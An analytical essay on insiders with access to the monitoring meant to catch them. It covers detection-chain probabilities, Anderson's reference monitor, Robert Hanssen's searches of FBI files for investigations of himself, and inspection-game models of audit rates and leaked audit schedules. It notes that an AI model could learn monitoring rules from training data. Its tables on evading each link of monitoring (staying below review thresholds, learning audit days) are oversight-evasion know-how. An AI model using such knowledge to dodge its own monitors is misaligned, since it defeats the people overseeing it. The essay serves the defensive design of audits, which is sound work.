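# Insiders with access to the monitoring meant to catch them

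## What it means for an insider to reach the monitoring

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, frequently searched the FBI's case files for his own name and address to see whether the bureau was investigating him. The computer system could log his searches, but the FBI reviewed such logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing, according to *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

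An *insider* is a person or system with authorised access to an organisation's information or machinery. Employees are the usual case, but contractors, cleaners and programs that run under their own accounts also qualify. Definitions differ on whether an insider must be human and whether it must misuse its access. NIST's *insider*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes one definition that covers any person with authorised access and another that covers any "entity", human or not, that misuses its access. Here, an insider may be a machine and need not have done anything wrong.

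*Monitoring* is everything that records, reviews or investigates an insider's conduct, from logs to a criminal inquiry. Much of it depends on the *audit log*, which NIST describes as a chronological record of system activities. The organisation keeps this log so that it can later review who did what on a system and when. An *administrator* is an insider whose job includes changing the system itself, and often its logs.

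Bishop and Gates argue in *Defining the Insider Threat* that being an insider is a matter of degree and depends on the resource in question. If the worry is that printed documents might leave the building, the janitor is an insider and two employees who work from home are not. The same is true of monitoring. The danger comes from an insider who has access to both the monitoring and something worth stealing, but a person can have one without the other. An accountant who can move millions may have no access to the log of her transfers, and a junior technician may control every log in the company without having access to anything worth stealing.

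### Four kinds of access

A shop with cameras, a till that logs every refund, and a guard can illustrate four kinds of access to monitoring. *Reading access* is the ability to see how the monitoring works or what it has found. An employee has it if she can see the back-office screen and so knows which aisle the cameras miss. *Altering access* is the ability to change, suppress or delete what the monitoring records. A supervisor who can remove refunds from the till's log has this access. *Building access* is the ability to write or configure the monitoring, and it belongs to the technician who decides where the cameras point. *Running access* is the ability to operate the monitoring or judge what it reports. The guard has it because he watches the screens and decides what goes into the incident book. Colson (2024), in the reference article *Insider threat*, includes people with these last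 two kinds of access among possible insiders, namely the person who configured the security system and security guards.

A dishonest employee with none of the four kinds of access can still try to escape notice by turning her back to the camera, keeping the sums small and waiting for a busy afternoon. This ordinary evasion relies on guesses about the monitoring, any of which may be wrong. With reading access, she can look up how the monitoring works instead of guessing, and can check again later. A wrong guess matters less to a supervisor with altering access, who can let the till log the refund and remove the entry afterwards. The technician knows where the blind spot is because the technician created it. The guard doesn't need a blind spot and can leave the evidence intact, because it goes to the guard.

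The four kinds are defined as abilities, regardless of how an insider got them. Bishop and Gates distinguish misusing legitimate access from using it to gain more, for instance by exploiting a flaw to turn an ordinary login into full control of a machine, and an insider can reach the monitoring either way.

Computer systems often divide these abilities more finely. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures, calls for organisations to specify what each role may do with audit records, and lists reading, writing, executing, appending and deleting. Someone who can append but not delete has only a weak form of altering access, because he can add false or distracting entries but cannot remove true ones. The catalogue also recommends removing altering access from some privileged users, leaving them with read-only access,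 so that they cannot delete records to cover their tracks.

### Detection as a chain

Monitoring exposes an insider only if several things happen in a row. The system has to record the act, the record has to survive, somebody has to review it, the reviewer has to recognise the act for what it is, and somebody then has to do something about it. The chance of all five is a product of conditional probabilities, where each factor is the chance that one link holds given that every earlier link has held:

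P(detection) = P(recorded) × P(preserved, given recorded) × P(reviewed, given preserved) × P(recognised, given reviewed) × P(acted on, given recognised)

Take some invented numbers. The system records 95% of relevant acts, every record survives, reviewers look at one record in ten, they recognise 60% of the misconduct they look at, and the organisation acts on 90% of what they recognise. Then

0.95 × 1.00 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.0513,

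or about 5%. Four of the five links look respectable, but the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Perfect recording would therefore buy almost nothing here, lifting the total from 5.1% to 5.4%. Erasing half of the relevant records halves it, to about 2.6%. Reviewing everything raises it tenfold, to about 51%.

The tenfold gain assumes that reviewers' recognition rate stays the same when they have ten times as much to read, which seems optimistic. If the rate fell from 0.60 to 0.20, the total would be about 17%, still more than three times the starting figure.

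The product also covers only one act and one route to detection. A colleague's tip may expose an insider whose records nobody opened. Repeated acts give the monitoring more chances to catch the insider, but only if something varies from one act to the next. If nobody reads the logs, the review factor is zero for every theft, so repetition doesn't make the monitoring more likely to catch the insider.

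*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), part of a research plan that James Anderson's company prepared for the US Air Force, already treated surveillance as a sequence of functions. It proposed work on "security surveillance", which meant detecting security-related events, recording and analysing the data, reporting to the staff responsible, and triggering a response. Anderson thought the response step was much neglected. He also listed, under integrity, the question of how to protect the surveillance itself and stop anyone from bypassing it. The four kinds of access are ways for that protection to fail, and they do not all affect the same step.

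| Link | Invented value | How access to the monitoring can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The system records the act | 0.95 | Reading: pick a route that leaves no record. Altering: suppress logging for an hour. Building: leave the act off the list of things to log. |
| The record survives | 1.00 | Altering: delete it. Building: set a short retention period. |
| Somebody reviews it | 0.10 | Reading: stay out of the sample. Building: write the sampling rule. Running: skip the record. |
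| The reviewer recognises it | 0.60 | Reading: imitate whatever passes as normal. Altering: change the details. Building: set the alarm threshold too high. Running: call it harmless. |
| Somebody acts | 0.90 | Reading: learn of the inquiry in time to stop or flee. Running: close the case. |

Reading access is unusual because the insider can lower their chance of review without altering the monitoring. The figure of 0.10 for review is an average over all records. Suppose the shop's reviewers check only refunds above £50, which make up a tenth of all refunds. An employee who has seen the rule and keeps to £45 has zero chance of review, though the shop's overall review rate is still 10%.

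Access to build the monitoring has the widest effect, because one setting can weaken a link in the chain for every later act, including acts by people who don't know the setting exists. Access to run the monitoring comes late in the chain, so good work at the earlier links doesn't protect against it. Even a complete and perfectly preserved record doesn't help if the only person who reads it is its subject and he closes the file.

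### A hard case: the employee who only knows

An employee learns in her induction training that hardly anybody reads the logs. She cannot open them and has no part in writing or reviewing them. Does she have reading access?

She is certainly an insider, and some official definitions would count her knowledge as part of what makes her one. *Changes to Insider Risk Definitions*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, gives the definition the agency has used since May 2023, in which an insider is someone who has, or once had, authorised access to or *knowledge of* the organisation's resources, including its processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *insider threat mitigation* also mentions an insider's "understanding of an organization" alongside authorised access.

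She does not, however, have access to the *monitoring*. Reading access is the ability to see how the monitoring works or what it has found, and she can see neither. She only remembers a figure that was true on the day of the training, so hers is a case of ordinary evasion based on an unusually good guess. If the company starts reviewing every log next month, an insider with reading access can find out, but she will go on believing the old figure until she loses her job because of it.

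She knows that the review rate is low, but not which tenth of the records the reviewers will pick. Knowing the rate may well make her more willing to steal, since she can work out that she probably won't be caught, but if she does steal, her chance of detection is the same 5% that anyone else would face.

The distinction between knowing a monitoring rule and being able to look it up matters in practice only to the extent that the monitoring changes. She could have kept below the £50 rule just as well as someone who had read it on a screen if the trainer had let it slip, and her review factor would also have dropped to zero. If the company then never changed the rule, her memory would serve her as well as access. An organisation that never varies its checks has in effect given reading access to everyone who attended the training.

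### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for a trustworthy check, which comes from the first volume of Anderson's Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Military computing at the time concentrated on keeping outsiders out. It dealt with insiders by clearing every user for the most secret material on the machine, which, as Anderson remarked, removed the internal threat by definition. But the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, which brought back the threat of a malicious user with legitimate access.

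Anderson proposed the *reference monitor*, a check that stands between users' programs and everything they might read, change or run, and compares each attempt with a list of what that user may do. He set three requirements. The check must always be invoked, so no program can go around it. It must be tamperproof, because a check that somebody can alter guarantees nothing. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know it works correctly in every case.

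He applied these tests to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this limit did not apply when the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the check either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and teams hired to break into it had succeeded.

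Unlike most monitoring, a reference monitor blocks actions a user isn't permitted to take, but an insider's misconduct often consists of things his account permits. A reference monitor that enforced Hanssen's existing permissions would not have stopped his searches. The three requirements are still a fairly good standard for judging monitoring.

An insider who can alter the monitoring breaks the requirement that it be tamperproof. NIST confines the management of audit logs to a few privileged users because people who are the subject of an audit may inhibit it or modify its records. Real systems tend to be built to a weaker standard. They may be *tamper-resistant*, meaning hard to alter, or *tamper-evident*, meaning that any alteration leaves a detectable sign.

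When an insider builds the monitoring, the weak point is verification. He can exempt his own account so that the check no longer always runs, and whether anyone notices depends on whether someone else can read and understand the whole system. Anderson worried about hidden "trap doors" of this sort. He concluded that everyone who designs or maintains such a system must be cleared and highly reliable, and he wanted the security functions kept in one or a few program modules.

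Running access breaks the requirement that the check always be invoked, at least if the guard counts as part of the check, and he should. Anderson held that if the check is suspended for certain programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and verifiable. A guard who decides when the check applies is also part of the apparatus, but no person can meet those requirements, because nobody could guarantee that a test of his judgement was complete.

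Read access breaks none of Anderson's three requirements, because none of them concerns secrecy. A check that always runs, that nobody can alter and that others have verified loses little when an insider learns how it works. Read access helps an insider where the monitoring already falls short, as it does with a review rate of 0.10. If reviewers looked at every record, knowing the sampling rule would not help a thief, although knowing what reviewers fail to recognise still would. Few organisations review everything, which may be why NIST calls for protecting audit information against unauthorised access as well as modification and deletion, and counts the log's settings and the audit reports as part of that information.

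## Reading the investigation: Robert Hanssen and the FBI's case files

The FBI reviewed hardly any of its computer logs in Hanssen's time, so an employee with access to its case files could gain a lot by looking through them, with little risk of being caught. Hanssen did this for years. The official inquiries describe him reading and copying files but not deleting or changing them to cover himself, so he is a fairly pure case of an insider using read access.

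Most of the public record on Hanssen comes from three documents. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001), by the FBI agent Stefan Pluta, sets out the evidence for arresting him. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) examines how he got the material. It was written by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, usually called the Webster Commission after its chairman, William Webster. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General then interviewed Hanssen at length and published a 31-page summary of its 674-page report in 2003. The full report remains secret.

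### From the file room to the garage

In the late 1970s, Hanssen worked on a criminal squad in the FBI's New York office. The office kept closed paper files in an unmonitored room that any agent could enter. He spent hours there reading Soviet espionage files unrelated to his job, and identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. In March 1979 he moved to counterintelligence, where he helped set up a new database on foreign officials, including intelligence officers, which the office assigned him to manage. That November he offered his services to the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service.

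Hanssen knew who several of the FBI's Soviet sources were, and their names were especially valuable to him because these sources were part of the monitoring that might expose him. A *mole*, a spy inside an intelligence service, has most to fear from someone on the other side who knows about him and changes allegiance. In *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), a follow-up to the Hanssen inquiry, the Inspector General called recruits inside hostile services the most valuable tool for identifying moles.

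He used this knowledge as early as his first period of spying, which ended in 1981, when he told the GRU that one of its own officers, known to the Americans as Top Hat, was working for the United States. According to the Webster Commission, he did so because he feared that Top Hat might be a threat to him. When he volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, he named three more officers the Americans had recruited. Pluta wrote that Hanssen betrayed these three expressly to protect himself. The Soviets executed two of them and imprisoned the third, though it is hard to say how much Hanssen's warning contributed, because the CIA officer Aldrich Ames betrayed the same men that year. In any case, Hanssen went beyond reading files by finding out who could expose him and getting the KGB to remove them, which didn't require him to alter an FBI record.

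In late 1986 the FBI set up a six-person task force to find out how it had lost two of the three, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The task force could not compile a list of the employees who had known about their cases because the FBI had controlled its documents so poorly. It did not investigate any employee who had known of the two men, and in September 1987 it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Hanssen had returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit at headquarters the month before. He later told the Inspector General that he had found the job "overwhelmingly attractive" because of its broad access. There he could read the FBI's studies of whether it had a mole. He passed the KGB a comprehensive review of that subject, with a cover sheet that limited it to people with a strict need to know.

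In December 1991 Hanssen collected $12,000 from the KGB and broke off contact. He later said he stopped out of guilt, and that he had confessed to priests. The Inspector General doubted this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were beginning a new joint mole hunt that Hanssen knew about. Both made it more likely that someone would expose him. All of these reasons could have been real, and we can't tell from the timing how much each one mattered to him. But if the hunt did scare him off, it did so without coming close to identifying him. Its March 1993 report listed 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations and had no comparable list for the FBI.

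In July 1993 Hanssen acted much more recklessly than he ever had as an active spy. He walked up to a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, said he was an FBI agent, and tried to hand him a package about double agents. The officer refused it. The Russian government, apparently suspecting an official provocation, protested to Washington, and the FBI opened an investigation to identify the man in the garage. Hanssen followed the investigation on the FBI's own computers, and it never identified him.

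The sources differ about which computer system Hanssen used. The Webster Commission wrote that he followed the case on the Automated Case Support system, but dated that system to 1995, two years after the approach. The Inspector General gave the same year and said only that he had used the FBI's computer system. Hanssen may have used an older system that the commission called by the later name, or he may have looked up the case after the newer system arrived. Either explanation would fit the finding that he could watch the FBI search for him.

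### The Automated Case Support system

The Automated Case Support (ACS) system came online in October 1995 as the FBI's official record of its investigations. It had a case index, a case management component and a store of documents. Almost everyone in the FBI could use it. After logging on with a personal identification number and password, an employee could search the full text of the documents for a word or phrase.

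From February 1995 until January 2001, Hanssen was the FBI's representative at a State Department office that deals with foreign embassies. The work took no more than a few hours a day and nobody supervised it. The FBI gave him a desktop computer there with a connection to ACS.

The Webster Commission described two restrictions on access to case files, which the system applied automatically to certain types of case and which agents could request for others. A "P" restriction limited a case to people with a role in it, and an "O" restriction limited it to the field office where it had begun. For some types of case, an employee without access would not even learn that the case existed, and the system would send the agent in charge a "silent hit", a notice that somebody had tried to find or view it. At least on paper, this was a rather good way to detect an insider's searches without revealing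 the case to him.

The design failed mostly because people didn't use it or didn't know how. The FBI trained its staff poorly on restrictions, and even the trainers disagreed about how restrictions worked. One specialist estimated that half of the agents she supported had never heard of restrictions until she explained them, after which the agents asked her to restrict about half of their cases. Agents often filed the same document in both a restricted case file and an administrative file that anyone could open. Staff also summarized restricted documents in a description field that was not restricted, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing".

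As a supervisor attached to headquarters, he could also open cases that the system otherwise kept within a field office. Administrators had excluded certain words, such as "Secret", from the search index, but he knew the FBI's programmes and people well enough to search for other terms that would appear in the documents he wanted. The commission found no sign that he had administrator rights on ACS or hacked into any of its files. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, and much of the rest was simply available to him.

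Some FBI offices had expected this. When the New York office tested the system in 1995, it gave an intern from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology an ordinary account and asked him to look for weaknesses. He reached several restricted files in an afternoon. New York's intelligence agents then generally refused to put their most sensitive material on ACS, against FBI policy. Hanssen was later found to have endangered only two of New York's human sources, both through paper documents that other offices had uploaded, whereas the Russian units in the Washington office lost many. The comparison is rough because the offices had different cases, but it suggests that keeping a file off the system protected it better than the restrictions did. It also left the official record incomplete, so investigators elsewhere might miss something they needed.

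### What he searched for

Hanssen used ACS to steal documents and to check on his own safety. After the FBI began to suspect him, it audited his account, and Pluta listed examples of searches that seemed to concern his own espionage. The examples include about 80 queries on 35 dates between July 1997 and January 2001, so a press count of 35 searches seems to be a count of days.

Many of the queries involve a *dead drop*, a hidden spot where a spy and his handlers leave packages for each other, or a *signal site*, where they leave a mark to show that a package is waiting. One of Hanssen's signal sites was the sign at Foxstone Park in Vienna, Virginia, about a mile from his house on Talisman Drive. The SVR in the queries is the Russian service that took over the KGB's foreign work.

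| Date | Some of the queries | What he could have learned from a match |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1997 | HANSSEN | Whether a file mentioned him |
| 30 July 1998 | 9414 TALISMAN; ROBERT P. HANSSEN; DEAD DROP AND WASHINGTON | Whether the FBI was interested in his house, or in drops near it |
| 12 April 1999 | TALISMAN DRIVE; WHITECEDAR COURT | The same for his current street and the one he lived on in 1985 |
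| 11 August 1999 | CCTV AND VIRGINIA; FOXSTONE | Whether the FBI had cameras in the area or knew of the park |
| 3 November 1999 | FOXSTONE AND VIENNA; VIENNA AND DROP | Whether it knew what the park was for |
| 18 January 2000 | SVR AND DEAD DROP NOT GRU | Whether it had found drops that his own handlers used |
| 21 December 2000 | ESPIONAGE, limited to the period since 1 November | Whether there was a new case |
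| 3 January 2001 | ROBERT HANSSEN | Whether he was the subject of it |

On 13 October 1998 Hanssen searched for DEAD DROP twice, once without a date limit and once only for the period since 1 August. He did much the same in August 1999 and on several days in 2000. The date limits show that he was checking for anything new since he last looked. Someone who only remembered how the monitoring worked could not have done this.

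Ten of the 35 dates fall in 1997 and 1998, when he had been out of touch with the Russians for years, so whatever he was worried about had already happened. The Webster Commission found that he also searched for several spellings of his name, the names of agents on the espionage squads, the code names of their investigations, and administrative files that might show whether the FBI had set aside resources to watch his drops. Searching the administrative files was clever because even if the investigators hid their case file, somebody would have to account for the cameras and overtime.

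### The find of spring 1999

In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation, a search for a mole. Hanssen was the mole they were looking for, but the investigators had focused on a CIA officer.

The investigators distrusted ACS, as everyone else did, and had never meant to put the case on it. According to the Inspector General, many of the documents ended up there anyway because of bad training, ordinary mistakes and carelessness about security. Hanssen had the suspect's real name within a day of finding the case.

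Hanssen now knew that the FBI was looking for a damaging spy and that it was looking in the wrong place. In July 1999, after more than seven years without working for the Russians, he went back to them. He told the Inspector General's team that he wanted to warn the Russians to "save" the CIA officer, and that the case offered the excitement he craved. He was also deep in debt and had set himself a target of about $100,000. The Inspector General accepted both the discovery and the debts as causes. His claim about saving the CIA officer flatters him and deserves some suspicion, but he did send the Russians the true names of several people under investigation for espionage.

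According to the Webster Commission, Hanssen later learned that the FBI had removed its surveillance devices from the suspect's home, saw that nobody was adding documents to the file, and concluded that the case was closed. He inferred that the FBI might now look elsewhere, possibly at him. The commission also treated the case as closed, which is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's account that Justice Department prosecutors were still considering charges against the CIA officer when the FBI identified Hanssen. Someone who can see only the file cannot easily tell whether an investigation has gone quiet because it is over, because it has moved to another office, or because the people running it have stopped trusting the computer.

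Reading the files also made him scornful of the people who kept them. In a November 2000 letter to the Russians, he wrote, "you overestimate the FBI's capacity to interdict you". He had good reason to think so, although the FBI had identified him by the end of that year.

### A log that nobody read

ACS logged who retrieved which files, and after Hanssen's arrest the FBI used the log to identify thousands of files he had opened. Detection failed at the review stage. Justice Department regulations required the system to have an audit function, but the FBI used it only after an allegation, so an employee whom nobody had accused ran almost no risk of review, however odd his searches.

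"Silent hit" alerts protected only cases with the right restrictions, and Hanssen did much of his reading in cases without them. A search for one's own name that found no restricted case would be logged but would not trigger one of these alerts.

The Inspector General thought an audit of Hanssen's searches would have identified him as worth investigating, because he could hardly have invented an innocent reason for repeatedly searching for his own name, his address and his drop sites. The Webster Commission agreed and pointed to other oddities, including more than twenty searches on members of the Clinton family, who were then in the White House.

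Some of Hanssen's searches look more suspicious in hindsight. Before anyone suspected him, an auditor would have learned nothing from a search for FOXSTONE, because the FBI didn't know that the park sign was a signal site. A counterintelligence agent might naturally search for DEAD DROP AND RUSSIA, and Hanssen headed a counterintelligence group at the State Department. No one seems to have counted how many innocent employees searched for their own names out of curiosity. If hundreds did, auditors would have had a long list of people to investigate.

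Hanssen was also good at explaining away suspicious behaviour. In 1992 he broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors, became nervous, and reported the break-in as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned this. In 1997 Earl Pitts, another FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, mentioned the hacking to his interrogators, but the FBI didn't follow up because it already knew about the break-in. Later, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on Hanssen's computer at the State Department. He said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and the FBI accepted this. It might have accepted an excuse for his searches of the case files too.

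Hanssen's searches for his own name and home address are much harder to dismiss, and an auditor could have seen they were strange without knowing anything about his drops. They appear on eight of the 35 dates. A simple rule comparing each query with the name and address of the person typing it would have flagged him by 25 July 1997, two years before he went back to the Russians and three and a half years before his arrest. On balance, the Inspector General's claim holds up, partly because it is modest. An audit would have given the FBI a reason to look at Hanssen, which it otherwise lacked until late 2000, and his bank deposits and missing documents would not have withstood much scrutiny. It is less certain that the FBI would have investigated him properly.

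Hanssen described a different outcome. He told the Webster Commission that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, "I probably wouldn't have been making the kind of queries that I was making." The two outcomes are compatible, and either would have helped the FBI. An audit he didn't know about might have caught him. If he had known about it, he would have stopped searching and left no trail, but he would also have lost his means of following the investigation and possibly some of the documents he sold.

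### What did expose him

In late 2000, the FBI received information that identified Hanssen as the mole. The Inspector General did not publish its source. According to Pluta, the evidence the FBI held by February 2001 included a plastic bag that Hanssen had wrapped around a package for the KGB, with two of his fingerprints on it. The FBI also had a recording of about two minutes of an August 1986 telephone call between Hanssen and a KGB officer. Two FBI analysts who had worked with Hanssen for years recognised his voice.

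The bag, at least, had once been in the KGB's hands, and Hanssen could not search the KGB's files to see what it had kept. He had always taken the danger of exposure through the KGB seriously. He never told his handlers his name, and wrote to them that anonymity was his best protection against betrayal by someone like himself. He had also betrayed the Soviet officers he thought might expose him.

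Once the FBI suspected Hanssen, it used methods he could not see in ACS. Surveillance teams saw him drive past the Foxstone Park sign four times on the evening of 12 December 2000. In January the FBI moved him back to headquarters by offering him a senior post, to watch him more closely, and then searched his car and office. He kept checking ACS, entering his own name on 3 January 2001 and searching again on three later days that month. The Webster Commission concluded that he apparently never learned of the investigation from the system.

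His last searches therefore gave him no warning, and may have falsely reassured him. He later claimed to have suspected a tracking device in his car, and the letter he prepared for his last drop told the Russians that it was time to withdraw from active service. He still delivered it, and the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001. By then the FBI had finally read the log of the searches he had made to protect himself, and the affidavit cited them as evidence that he was the spy.

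### The remedies, and Leandro Aragoncillo

The Inspector General made 21 recommendations in 2003, including one for two computer audit programmes. The first would report improper access to sensitive cases as it happened, and the second would look for employees using the FBI's systems to find out whether they were under investigation. The FBI had begun some auditing since Hanssen's arrest, but it left the reviewing to the agents on each case and told them about an intrusion only afterwards.

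In October 2001, agents investigating the September 11 attacks complained that restrictions on ACS were keeping them from files that might matter. Senior managers responded by ending the automatic "O" restriction for sixteen types of case and the automatic "P" restriction for three. Agents had less than a day to ask for exceptions. The Webster Commission thought the decision might well be defensible, but objected that the managers had made it essentially without the FBI's security staff. When the Inspector General pressed for repairs to ACS itself, the FBI answered in July 2003 that such repairs "would not be a smart business decision" because a new system, the Virtual Case File, was on its way. The FBI abandoned the Virtual Case File in January 2005 and started on another replacement, Sentinel, which it hoped to finish in December 2009.

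ACS therefore stayed in service. The Inspector General found that by 2007 the FBI had installed significant monitoring on its main systems and fixed some of the weaknesses Hanssen had exploited. The details were secret, so outsiders could not judge how good the new monitoring was, but they could look at what had happened in New Jersey.

Leandro Aragoncillo joined the FBI as an intelligence analyst at Fort Monmouth in July 2004. He searched ACS daily for documents he had no need to see, and over three and a half months he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them classified Secret. He passed them to current and former Philippine officials. His case tests whether anyone was reading the ACS log by then. Nothing in the Inspector General's account suggests that he searched for records about himself, so it isn't a second case of an insider reading the investigation.

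On 5 November 2004, before any auditor had noticed a problem, an analyst walking past Aragoncillo's desk saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew that his group worked on terrorism and that he was Filipino, and she told the office's security officer the same day. According to the officer's note of the meeting, she mentioned that people had grown more careful since Hanssen. The officer told her he doubted there was a problem, because Aragoncillo's screen faced into the room and he would hardly read forbidden files where everyone could see them. The officer later told the Inspector General that he had never considered an audit.

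In March 2005 the office reported Aragoncillo to the FBI's Security Division over a separate matter, his involvement in an associate's immigration case. The report went to a unit that handled ordinary misconduct. The head of the office did not hear about the analyst's warning until late June, when he recommended an audit of Aragoncillo's searches. The audit covered a single month. When the results came in July, the FBI immediately opened an espionage investigation, and it arrested him in September. The log had been available throughout the eight months since the warning. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted the inspector general, Glenn Fine, as finding that the FBI should have caught on "significantly earlier".

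The FBI had not reviewed Hanssen's log because it had no allegation against him. A colleague warned the FBI about Aragoncillo four months after he joined, but it still did not review his log until the following summer. The Inspector General had asked for two audit programmes in 2003. One was aimed at employees checking on themselves and would have missed Aragoncillo, who searched for "Philippines". The other was meant to report improper access to sensitive cases as it happened, and might have caught him if it covered the files he opened. The Inspector General reported that, in response to the follow-up, the FBI agreed to set up a unit solely to find out whether someone had penetrated the bureau, an idea it had previously rejected.

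### What reading gave him, and what it cost

Hanssen's access gave him some warning, but less than his 1999 discovery suggests. He knew through his work about the mole hunt that may have made him stop spying in 1991, years before ACS existed. When he found the later hunt on ACS, he resumed spying. In the last months, when a warning would have been most useful, ACS gave him none.

Hanssen's searches of the FBI's case files mostly reassured him. He repeatedly looked for references to himself and apparently found none. Until late 2000 he was right to be reassured, because the FBI's search for the mole had not led it to open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. But this depended on investigators keeping their cases where he could see them. Once they hid the case against him, an empty result would look the same to him but no longer meant that he was safe.

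Hanssen probably benefited most from knowing the gaps in the FBI's security. He knew that nobody checked documents at the door, that agents left restricted material in open files, and that no one was likely to ask about his searches. He learned some of this from the files and the rest from 25 years in the building. He told his interrogators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He said this when a life sentence was already likely, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the care he took to keep checking.

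His searches also left an unusually incriminating trail. Someone who opens a file he shouldn't see can say that he was curious or had misunderstood his assignment. But Hanssen looked up his own name, his street, his previous street and the park where he signaled to the Russians, so the log showed what he was afraid of. The searches had no consequences for more than three years because nobody read them, but he couldn't erase them, and they were still in the log when the FBI had a reason to look.

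## What knowledge of the monitoring is worth

Hanssen knew that the FBI seldom read its logs, and he could also search for a case against himself. Revealing the second kind of knowledge does an organisation much more harm than revealing the first. Suppose a company audits its employees' transactions on one day in ten, chosen at random. An employee may know *the rule* (the company audits one day in ten), *the draw* (today is one of those days) or *the live case* (the company already suspects her and is investigating). People with no access to the monitoring can learn the rule from a colleague or a published policy, and an AI model can learn it from its training data. To learn the draw or the live case, an insider would usually need read access to the monitoring or a careless investigator.

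### The inspection game

An *inspection game* is a mathematical model of an inspector who cannot check everything and an inspectee who might gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses, including auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

The basic result is short. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived it for a state that has signed an arms control treaty, but it works equally well for an insider. Let g be what he gains if nobody notices, L what he loses if someone catches him, and p the chance of an inspection. Assume for now that an inspection always exposes wrongdoing. Honesty is worth zero, and wrongdoing is worth on average

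(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is zero or less, so wrongdoing does not pay, once

p ≥ g / (g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%. At exactly 10% the insider is indifferent, so a prudent organisation would go slightly higher.

Avenhaus also applied the model to ticket checks in Munich. A fare dodger saves the fare, but if an inspector catches him he pays the fine instead. So g is the fare, L is the fine minus the fare, and the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. If the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check one passenger in twenty. Munich's figures roughly met this condition, and the model predicts that fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them, and so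 knew a check was coming.

### Publishing the rule

The derivation holds even if the insider knows p. If he knows that p is exactly 10%, for example, he still gains nothing by misbehaving.

Publishing the rule can even reduce cheating. Without a commitment from the inspector, some cheating persists, because if everyone were honest the inspector would save money by not checking. In Avenhaus's ticket model, the share of passengers who dodge settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 5% if a check costs €2 and the fine is €40. An inspector who can commit to a rate avoids this problem. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspector who openly commits to a "roulette wheel" that decides at each stage whether he inspects. He inspects at the same rate as he would without the commitment, but the inspectee now obeys the rules for as long as any inspections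 remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) also has the inspector notify the inspectee of the procedures in advance.

The commitment has to be credible, which is hard when employees behave well and every audit looks like a waste of money. The inspector's reputation may be enough to make it credible. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, modelled a far-sighted inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders with limited reasoning ability, and showed that this inspector does as well as one who can commit to an inspection rate.

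Publishing the rule works only if the real rate is high enough. A company that audits 2% of days while its employees believe it audits 20% would weaken deterrence by telling them the real rate.

The rule must also leave something to chance. If the shop that reviewed only refunds above £50 published its rule, insiders would know exactly which refunds would be reviewed. A fixed quota has a milder form of the same defect. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections and the inspectee can count them. With one inspection in ten days and L again nine times g, his formulas give the inspector a 1 in 19 chance of using it on each of the first nine days and a 10 in 19 chance of saving it for the last. The insider behaves until the inspection comes and then steals on every remaining day, averaging about 2.4 thefts per ten days.

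A company that instead decides at random each morning, with a 10% chance of auditing that day, also averages one audit every ten days. But yesterday's audit doesn't affect the chance of one today, so the insider never gets a safe day. The company has to accept that it will sometimes audit three days in a fortnight and sometimes none.

### Seeing the draw

If a company audits one day in ten and an insider knows which day, he steals on the other nine. The audits no longer deter him, and auditing half of all days would only leave him fewer days to steal on.

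Most tip-offs are less reliable than this. Suppose an employee has a friend in the finance department who hears about 80% of audits in advance and never gives a false warning. In 100 days there are 10 audits, and the friend warns her of 8. The other 92 days pass without a warning, and 2 of them have audits. The chance of an audit on one of those days is therefore 2/92, or about 2.2%, and a theft is worth about 0.78 to her on average, compared with zero without the friend.

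To restore deterrence, the company must raise its audit rate p until the chance of an audit after silence is back to 10%:

0.2p / (1 − 0.8p) = 0.1, so p = 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36.

It needs to audit about 36% of days, more than three and a half times as many as before. The same calculation for other leaks gives:

| Share of audits she hears about | Chance of an audit after silence, if the company audits 10% of days | Audit rate needed to deter her after silence |
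|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 69% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A company with a bad leak would do better to fix it than to pay for all those audits. It could also spread false warnings, for instance by booking the auditors' usual meeting room on days without an audit. If the friend hears a warning on 80% of ordinary days too, the absence of a warning carries no information, and the original 10% audit rate is enough again.

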